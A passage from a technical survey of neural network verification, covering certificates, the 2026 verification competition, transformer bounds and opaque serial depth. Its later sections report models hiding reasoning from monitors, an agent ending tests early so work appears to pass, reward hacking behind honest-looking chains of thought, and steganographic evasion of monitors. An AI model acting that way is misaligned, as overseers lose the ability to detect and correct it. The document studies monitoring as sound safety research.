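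For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The search found none among the test images at the standard radii, which ranged from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the models by adding a large constant in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. These changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in floating point, as in the sum above. The altered model for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. Murray proved that 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the standard radius were false. For the altered model that classified small colour photographs, Murray proved that 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

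Murray corrects for this by calculating how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within the radius, and requiring the winning class to lead by that much more. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. The extra requirement reduced accuracy only slightly except on the colour photographs, where measuring the network at higher precision recovered most of the lost accuracy.

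Another option is to verify the floating-point program directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. One of them, ESBMC, with its default settings, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. The complexity theory is also different here, because the NP-completeness proof assumes exact arithmetic. For floating-point formats with a fixed-width exponent, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) gives an algorithm that uses polynomial memory, though such algorithms can still take exponential time.

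Rounding errors can make even a counterexample doubtful. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property, as long as they were within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a tool that had proved the property.

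### Certificates that a separate program can check

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug can make one report a false proof. A user can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that no counterexample exists needs other evidence. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof certificate, which a much simpler program can check.

For branch-and-bound, the certificate is a tree of cases with a short calculation at the end of each branch. Take the case in which a and b are both zero or positive, so that f = 2x₁. A violation would require 2x₁ to be at least 2.5, which the verifier writes as −2x₁ ≤ −2.5. The region also requires x₁ ≤ 1. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives

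0 ≤ −0.5,

which is false, so this case contains no violation. The certificate for the case consists of the multipliers 1 and 2.

In general, the verifier writes the constraints of a case as Ax ≤ b, where A is now a table of coefficients, x lists the variables and b lists the limits. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states what the checker must confirm about the list of multipliers λ:

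λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The first condition preserves the direction of the inequalities, the second makes all the variables cancel, and the third leaves a contradiction. The checker also confirms that the cases cover the whole region and that every bound used has its own proof. For example, the case where a is negative uses the line b/2 + 1 to bound the second ReLU, which is valid only if b lies between −2 and 2.

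The verifier can find the multipliers by any method, including one that rounds its numbers or contains bugs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has the checker use exact fractions, so a wrong certificate always fails the test. The paper also proves that a contradiction among constraints on d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The small network has two inputs, so three multipliers are enough for each case.

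*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by the kind of certificate they construct. Some need only one calculation for the whole input region. Others divide the region into pieces and bound the output on each, or show that no combination of active and inactive ReLUs is compatible with a violation of the property.

The calculation for each case is short, but there may be a huge number of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the tree of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units, and that storing a proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that verifiers also record lemmas, tighter bounds derived during the search, each with its own list of multipliers. A better format may not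 keep proofs short, because most complexity theorists believe that NP differs from coNP. If they are right, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof in any format that a computer can check quickly.

A valid certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, but the checker must be correct and must read the same weights that the deployed system uses. The checker also computes with exact fractions, while the deployed system rounds its calculations, so a guarantee for the deployed system needs a separate limit on rounding errors, such as Murray's. Murray proved the theory behind that limit in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the experiments used a separate Python certifier that nobody has formally verified.

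## The size of network for which proofs succeed

The annual verification competition is the best controlled test of where these proofs succeed. Every tool attempts the same problems on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on the 3,373 problems of its main division. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. A tool gained 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gained none for answering "unknown", and lost 150 for an incorrect answer.

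The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. One of the organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, tries linear bounds and then stops. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs.

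Verification has become much faster. The ACAS Xu properties originally took from seconds to days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds each. But the overall figure of 94% is weak evidence of performance on large networks, because nearly a third of the problems came from a single benchmark whose networks have 30 inputs and about 4,000 weights.

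### Why parameter counts mislead

α,β-CROWN proved every property the organisers posed about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and the largest network in the competition. But it left more than a third of the problems unsolved for vision transformers with about 70,000 weights. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
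|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
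| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Several things matter more than the number of weights, including how much of the input can change. Some of the VGG16 properties allow changes to only a few pixels. Most ReLUs then keep the same sign throughout the region, so the network is almost linear there and the verifier has few cases to check. The lattice networks have up to 67 million weights, many of them zero, but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the whole input square into small pieces.

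Whether a proof succeeds also depends on the type of arithmetic the network uses. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers. These networks restrict weights or activations to −1 and 1, so a tiny change in the input can make an activation jump.

The benchmarks also differ in how their designers chose the problems. For the vision transformers, which have two or three layers, each colour value may change by at most 1/255, one level on the usual scale. The designers removed images that a simple linear-bound method could prove, so the success rate of 123 out of 200 covers only the harder cases. Each case had a time limit of 100 seconds, whereas the VGG16 limits averaged 20 minutes.

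Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed linear bounds for a network with more than a billion weights on one graphics processor, using about 27 gigabytes of memory. The network had a single hidden layer, so errors could not build up across layers. They were measuring memory use, and the size of this network does not show whether a verifier could prove a useful property of a deep one.

### What the wrong answers mean

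Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, Act 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each.

These totals count both invalid counterexamples and false proofs. Agate's developer traced its poor result partly to a bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported. Running the network exposes an invalid counterexample but not a false proof. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The 1,982 "proofs" are therefore strictly claims that no competitor refuted.

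SobolBox shows how weak that test can be, because a verifier can have a good record just by guessing well. SobolBox samples a network as a black box, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if none of the outputs it found violate it. Its developer describes these results as unsound. Yet SobolBox reported 204 properties as proved, and the organisers recorded only two incorrect results for it.

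The vision transformer results have the same problem. Act reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the overall winner reported 123. Act may have better bounds for transformers, but a tool that always answered "proved" would probably also have scored 200, because the benchmark's designers had removed almost every case with a known counterexample. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

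Another benchmark tests soundness directly by planting counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN made its one recorded error there, and NeuralSAT made eight. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check. That would matter especially for a tool like Vibecheck, which had no recorded errors but was written by an AI system.

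### Training a network so that a proof succeeds

A developer who wants a certificate can also train the network to be easier to verify. Certified training adds the verifier's bounds to the training objective. For each training image, the program calculates interval bounds on the network's outputs over all small changes to the image, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong label. Training then favours weights that give the right answer and keep the bounds tight.

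Interval bounds overestimate what an attacker can do, so training on them alone constrains the network too much. Attacks can miss counterexamples, so they underestimate what an attacker can do. MTL-IBP, the method used to train the networks in the next table, combines a penalty based on attacks with one based on interval bounds.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which there is also a proof that no allowed change alters the label.

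| Images and largest change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

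Ordinary training gives well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. Certifying a network against changes of 8/255, which are still hard for a person to notice, reduces its accuracy by more than a third, and the certificate then covers only about one image in three.

The timeouts make the certified figures hard to compare. At 2/255, the normal network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's between 60.3% and 74.6%, depending on how many of the undecided images are safe. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, and its lower certified figure could be due entirely to timeouts. Across all six networks, the verifier ran for about 35 days in total on the 2,994 images that timed out.

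It is unclear whether a similar approach could work for language models. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue against a related method, training a transformer to have a small Lipschitz constant. Their reasons are that limits on each layer combine into an overly pessimistic bound when there are many layers, and that these limits prevent attention from switching sharply between tokens, which a model must do to follow exact rules.

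### Attempts on transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers calculate how much each token should draw on the others. An attention layer multiplies two quantities, usually called q and k, that both depend on the input. The earlier linear bounds relied on activations being multiplied by fixed weights, so the product of q and k needs new bounds.

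Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Two different planes lie above their product:

qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k.

At q = −1 and k = 1, the first plane gives −1, which is exact, and the second gives 3. At q = 1 and k = −1, the values are swapped, so the second plane is exact. An earlier method always used the first plane. Taking the smaller of the two values at every point would give a tighter bound, but the bound would no longer be linear, and the number of planes would grow exponentially with the number of layers.

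Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, solve this by writing the smaller plane with a ReLU:

(1 + q − k) − ReLU(2q − 2k).

As in CROWN, a line αz can replace the ReLU, so the product is at most

1 + (1 − 2α)(q − k).

Setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of the two original planes, and an intermediate value gives a plane between them. The verifier can search for the α that gives the tightest final bound, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

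Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten small transformers, including TinyBERT, that assign a sentiment label to a whole text but do not write answers. They tried to prove that the label stays the same when the embeddings of chosen words (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) move by up to a distance ε. The new bounds certified more than the earlier method's on most of the 1,400 tasks, but took longer to compute.

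Memory also limits network size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors and reassembled each layer only when needed. The bounds were identical to those from one processor, and peak memory fell by 34–39% for wide networks. But this did not help branch-and-bound, where the adjustable slopes for each unit in each case take up most of the memory. A vision transformer with 75,000 weights (0.3 megabytes) needed about a gigabyte on each processor. The experiment confirmed that the split calculation was correct for a transformer, but it did not involve a language model.

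*ZonoGPT* (2026), from the developers of NeuralSAT, works towards an abstract domain for larger GPT models. An abstract domain is a compact way to describe all the activations that a set of inputs could produce.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested the largest language model in this group, GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and 12 layers. It tried to certify that the model's predicted next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. The method builds its bounds from derivatives, which measure how quickly the output changes at the original input, and widens them by a safety factor. For embedding changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 texts with a safety factor of 1.5 and 40% with a factor of 2.

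These certificates are not proofs, because the safety factor is supported only by tests using random samples and attacks. With a factor of 2, these tests found no false certificates in 450 combinations of text and radius for GPT-2 and the much smaller BERT-tiny. But only certified cases can produce a false certificate, and GPT-2 had about 20 of them at a radius of 0.002. Even if the tests never missed a counterexample and the texts were a random sample, 20 correct certificates would be consistent with a false-certificate rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The tests could also miss a hidden trigger within the radius.

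Agarwal and colleagues instead propose converting a transformer with one attention layer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time and multiplies weights along its path. Computer scientists already have methods for checking such machines.

1. Rewrite the attention calculation as a recurrent network, which updates a running total as it reads each token.
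2. Build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output on the two joined together.
3. Compress the table by keeping only its strongest patterns, and read the automaton's states and weights from the result.

The error depends on how much the compression discards. The method is difficult to apply because the table is so large. Even with beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a table with about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer, so they have not yet proved any property of one.

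Researchers can also replace the transformer with something easier to check. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting that can express many of the tasks transformers can learn. A program for balanced brackets, for example, counts opening and closing brackets and checks that the closing ones do not outnumber the opening ones at any point. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into a form that existing model checkers can process, and can then test whether two programs accept the same strings, whatever their length. Learning and verifying each of their examples took at most 300 seconds.

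A proof of this kind is about the program, which Jiang and colleagues learn from examples of correct and incorrect strings. To apply it to a trained model, someone would have to prove that the model computes the same function. Jiang and colleagues note that verifying transformers is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. A fixed limit on prompt length removes this barrier by making the number of prompts finite, but there would still be far too many to test them all.

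### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General-purpose verifiers treat a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Someone who knows how the network works might be able to write a much shorter proof. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement.

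They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million possible lists, and running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. A proof can also be based on a simple explanation of the model, which is that it attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to.

1. For every pair of numbers, calculate from the weights how much more attention the larger one receives, given each possible last number in the list.
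2. For every number, calculate how strongly attention to it raises its own score compared with the scores of other answers.
3. Find the lists for which the correct answer wins even if everything else in the network pushes against it as hard as possible. Their share is a lower bound on accuracy.

The first step takes at most 64³ (about 260,000) comparisons however long the lists are, even though each extra number in a list multiplies the number of lists by 64.

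Gross and colleagues compared 102 such proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but more faithful explanations gave tighter ones. The main difficulty was noise, the many small irregularities in trained weights that no explanation covers. The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which the effects of these irregularities all add up. In practice they mostly cancel out, but proving this can take almost as much work as checking every input.

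Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Compact proofs avoid this danger because the proof must bound the effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. A wrong explanation therefore weakens the bound but doesn't make it false. In a large model, however, the unexplained part could be so big that the bound would be useless.

Anthropic, which has one of the largest interpretability teams, no longer makes complete explanations its main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic uses tools that do this in its monitors. A partial description can help a monitor, but a compact proof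 also needs a limit on everything the description leaves out. The decision makes it less likely that the explanations compact proofs require will arrive soon, though it doesn't show that such proofs are impossible for large models.

### Computing the bounds and stating the property

Better algorithms and faster processors could reduce the time needed to compute bounds, but they would not solve the separate problem of formally defining "harmful".

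The competition's largest benchmark shows how hard it is to state even a modest property of language. It covers two safety filters, one that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and one that screens medical questions. Its designers varied each sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They converted each variation into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property holds if the filter labels every point in the box correctly.

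α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, so computation is no longer the difficulty here. The difficulty is what the answers mean. A new rephrasing can fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample may be a point inside the box that corresponds to no sentence at all. The proof also covers only the small filter, with its 128 hidden units, and not the much larger language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

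Another option is to let a second network define the property. The image generators in the competition have to draw a car at a requested distance. No formula defines which pictures show a car at 20 metres, so the designers attached a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the estimate is wrong for some unusual picture, the proof is still valid, but the car may be at the wrong distance.

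A developer could likewise define "harmful" as whatever a particular classifier flags, but that definition would have the same weakness. The verifier would also have to bound the classifier and the assistant together, over every prompt and every answer the assistant might give.

Some properties of a language model, such as "never prints this password", are easy to state exactly, and computation is the only obstacle to proving them. But GPT-2 is tiny by the standards of 2026, and the certificates for it cover only a single predicted token under small changes to the embeddings of one text. A proof about the password would have to cover every prompt and every token of every answer.

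## What can be certified about a model's reasoning

Even a proof that covered every prompt would not show how a system produces its answers. For example, two programs might both multiply whole numbers from 1 to 42, one using the method taught in schools and the other looking up the answer in a table of all 1,764 products. An evaluator could test every possible question and still not know which program is running.

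### What limits on size and time add

Limits on a system's resources can rule out some explanations of its correct answers. A table of products for pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries. If the evaluator knows that the system can store at most 10¹⁵ entries and has no outside connection, the chance that its table contains a randomly chosen question is at most about 10⁻²⁵. A single correct answer is then strong evidence that the system calculates, but it doesn't show which of several multiplication methods the system uses.

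Timing can rule out long sequential calculations. If the hardware can perform at most a billion consecutive operations per second, an answer that arrives in 0.02 seconds took at most 20 million consecutive steps, though the system may have done far more work in parallel. A slow answer shows even less, because a system can wait before it replies.

Both arguments depend on facts about the machine that cannot be learned from its outputs. Knowing the architecture (the layout of the network's calculations) gives a much lower limit on the number of consecutive steps.

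### Opaque serial depth

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed stack of layers. Results move only from lower layers to higher ones, both within a pass and when a later pass reuses stored results from an earlier one. The model can send a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by writing a token, which the next pass reads. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer.

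Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number.

1. Write the whole computation as a circuit, in which wires connect simple operations called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number.
2. Mark the points in the circuit that people can read. For an ordinary language model, these are the input tokens and every token the model writes.
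3. Find the longest path between readable points that passes through no other readable point, and count its gates.
4. Many circuits compute the same function, so use the one that makes this longest path as short as possible.

The result is the opaque serial depth, the largest number of consecutive steps the model can take without writing anything readable. Step 4 makes it independent of what a programmer chooses to call a layer. A big enough lookup table can replace any calculation with a shallow circuit, so the definition allows only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights.

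Finding the best circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLUs each, and one output.

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
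3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 9, but the true depth of this network is 1. The rules count any function of a single number as one gate if a smooth formula describes each of its pieces. A ReLU network with one input and one output is such a function because its graph consists of straight segments. This shortcut doesn't work for a model with thousands of inputs, but the true depth of such a model could also be well below its upper bound.

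Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Working out such a bound by hand can take several hours. An automatic calculator takes seconds, and its bounds for these models are 27–29% higher than those worked out by hand. It needs the architecture but not the trained weights.

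### How the limit grows

Text length barely affects the bound for a transformer. Doubling the length adds 20 steps for the 27B model, because attention can add up twice as many numbers with one more round of pairing. This does not hold for recurrent networks, which pass an unreadable internal state from each token to the next, or for models with latent reasoning, which feed their final activations back into their first layer instead of turning them into a word.

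The table shows how the bounds grow, ignoring constant factors. L is the number of layers, D is the number of activations per token in each layer, and C is the number of reasoning steps before the answer.

| Design | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with latent reasoning | L · C(log T + log D) |

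If the 27B model took 1,000 reasoning steps in activations instead of words, its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. A model that can read and rewrite a memory that people can't read, and keep it from one conversation to the next, has no bound in terms of L, T and D, because hidden work can build up for as long as people use the model.

### What a few thousand hidden steps allow

A bound of 11,662 steps is far too high to rule out a hidden trigger. A circuit can recognise a ten-token password in five steps, one to compare all ten tokens with the secret sequence and four to combine the results. Even a model with an opaque serial depth of 10 could do that without writing any text.

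Depth also doesn't measure how much work happens in parallel. A model could examine a thousand plans at once as long as none took too many consecutive steps.

It's hard to say which kinds of reasoning would exceed the limit of 11,662 steps. Each step is a single arithmetic operation, which does far less than a single thought. Adding 4,096 numbers, for instance, takes 12 sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that computers can solve efficiently have no low-depth circuits of reasonable size. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain outcomes. These results describe how depth must grow as problems get larger, so they don't show that a particular task, such as planning a given cyberattack, takes more than 11,662 steps.

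The guarantee is therefore narrow. Any calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the bound must pass through the written tokens, but those tokens may not mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text so that no efficient test can detect them.

### A definition that can be applied before training

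The depth depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. The first is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at those points. The second is to ask whether training pushed the model to write like a person there, and how strongly it pushed in other directions. Both involve judgement, and the first requires a trained model.

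Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. A point counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model began by learning to imitate material that people can understand, such as text or code, at that point.
2. Nearly every token it can produce there got its meaning from that initial training. A few special markers, such as one for the end of the text, are allowed.
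3. Nobody has since changed the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

These conditions exclude latent reasoning and reasoning in invented tokens that have no meaning in any human language. A developer can check all three conditions from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use before training begins.

Later training, such as rewarding correct answers or copying another model's outputs, normally leaves the classification unchanged, even if the chain of thought turns into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a rule that required legible reasoning would encourage developers to train models to write tidy English, which could make the text a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. Their rule also gives developers a fixed number to consider when choosing an architecture.

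The measure does not capture some of the changes that matter most to a person reading the text. Two models can have the same depth even if one produces clear explanations and the other produces nonsense. A developer can use the measure to check whether a design leaves room for long hidden calculations, but not whether a finished model's reasoning is readable.

Sheffield and colleagues also let each gate apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do work that previously took several. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Depths calculated under different gate rules are therefore not comparable. For models with secret designs, they recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

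The count can also be misleading for a single model. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, a repeated normalisation step adds 12,200 to the depth. Each instance handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could not do any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition but still think the measure is useful for detecting large changes. They estimate that depth would grow by about 22% a year if the current type of transformer kept growing at its historical rate, whereas a switch to latent reasoning could multiply it by a thousand at once.

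Outsiders usually have to trust the developer about the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Yet TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. The cause is unclear. A modest increase in depth may have contributed, but training can also make reasoning harder to monitor without changing the depth.

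### Whether the answer follows the written reasoning

If a chain of thought ends with a decision to refuse, a reader will expect a refusal. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this by applying BEAVER, their program for adding up the probabilities of possible answers, to two reasoning models. For each of two tasks, they sampled 50 chains of thought on each of ten prompts. They then fixed each chain and bounded the probability that the answer after it would break the rules. As before, "risky" means that this probability is above 10%.

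They counted a chain as safe in the toxicity task if its last three paragraphs contained a refusal, and in the code task if its last drafted block of code passed the security check.

| Model | Task | Safe chains | Followed by a certified risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Insecure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
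| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Insecure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

The low toxicity figures are less reassuring than they look, because BEAVER left most of the other answers undecided. After the 301 refusing chains from Qwen, it certified only one answer as safe, again because a refusal has so many possible phrasings. The true share of risky answers could therefore be anywhere between 3.0% and 99.7%. For the DeepSeek model, it lies between 5.8% and 56%.

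The high figures for code also need careful interpretation. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line would have appeared, and the answer then added that line. The model had therefore not drafted secure code and then replaced it, but someone who read only the chain would still have missed the problem.

The experiment proved that the written text can affect the answer. For seven of the ten toxicity prompts, the DeepSeek model's answer was certified risky after some chains and certified safe after others. The prompt and the weights were the same each time, so the chain's text must have made the difference. The same happened for nine of DeepSeek's ten code prompts and five of Qwen's. Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

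### Whether the text gives the real reasons

A chain of thought can determine a model's answer without mentioning everything that influenced the model. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested for this by adding hints to questions. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a reader can check whether the chain mentions the hint. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint only about one time in four.

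A model's written reasoning can still help a monitor a lot. Naru News also describes an OpenAI experiment on an agent that ended tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the agent's reasoning caught 95%.

That advantage can disappear if developers penalise what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that strong training pressure on the written reasoning made a model hide its intentions while it continued to misbehave.

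Google later saw a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that relied on the model mentioning them could have caught at most 89% at the start of the run and 64% at the end.

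*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a run with pressure on the reasoning, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one small run that was not part of any production model.

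The run shows why a bound on depth cannot certify that a chain of thought is honest. Training changed the weights but not the architecture, so the upper bound on opaque serial depth stayed the same, even though the written reasoning became much less informative.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning misleading even without directly penalising that reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open-weight models learned to cheat on tasks in experiments. When training penalised the models for drifting too far from the original model's outputs, they still cheated, but their chains of thought described honest attempts to solve the problem. Earlier studies disagreed about whether ordinary training with rewards makes the reasoning harder to monitor, according to *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*.

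### What changing the reasoning can show

An intervention test makes a change and observes the effect. The hint experiment changes the prompt, but an evaluator can also edit the chain of thought, for example by inserting an error, deleting a step or replacing the conclusion, and let the model continue. If the answer changes more than it does between samples without the edit, the edited text mattered for that prompt. If it doesn't, the model may have corrected the error or worked out the answer again from the prompt.

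These tests can produce a narrow statistical guarantee. If an evaluator replaces the conclusion in 300 independently sampled chains and the answer follows the new conclusion every time, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would do so for at least 99% of chains from the same distribution. But the guarantee covers only that kind of edit and that distribution of prompts, and the edited chains may be unlike anything the model would write itself.

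Even a perfect score would not show that the original text gave the real reasons. A model might choose answer B because of a hint, write a plausible argument for B that leaves out the hint, and then give whatever answer the argument supports. If the evaluator changes the argument's conclusion to C, the model answers C, so it passes every test of this kind even though its original argument left out the reason for its choice. The test therefore provides only indirect evidence of honesty.

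In harder tests, researchers try to defeat a monitor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies of tasks on which models perform well only if they write out their reasoning. When asked to complete the tasks without revealing a particular behaviour to a monitor, the models struggled. This supports the idea that necessary reasoning is hard to hide, but the evidence is limited to the models and prompts in those studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a model trained specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually succeed.

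Paraphrasing tests whether a model depends on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words in its reasoning. After each step, another program rewords the reasoning, which should destroy any code hidden in the original wording. If the model performs just as well, it probably did not need such a code. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording can moderately reduce performance in current models, sometimes for harmless reasons such as the loss of words that express doubt.

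The paraphrasing has to be frequent, because a model could otherwise complete a hidden calculation between rewrites and output only the result in plain words. An average score would also miss a model that used a hidden code in one run in a million. A developer could run the paraphraser permanently, but the model would then be much more expensive to use and could still give ordinary words a secret meaning that survives rewording.

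For some tasks, users can check a model's answer without knowing whether the model is honest. If the model supplies a formal proof with its answer, a separate program can check each step, regardless of how the model found the proof.

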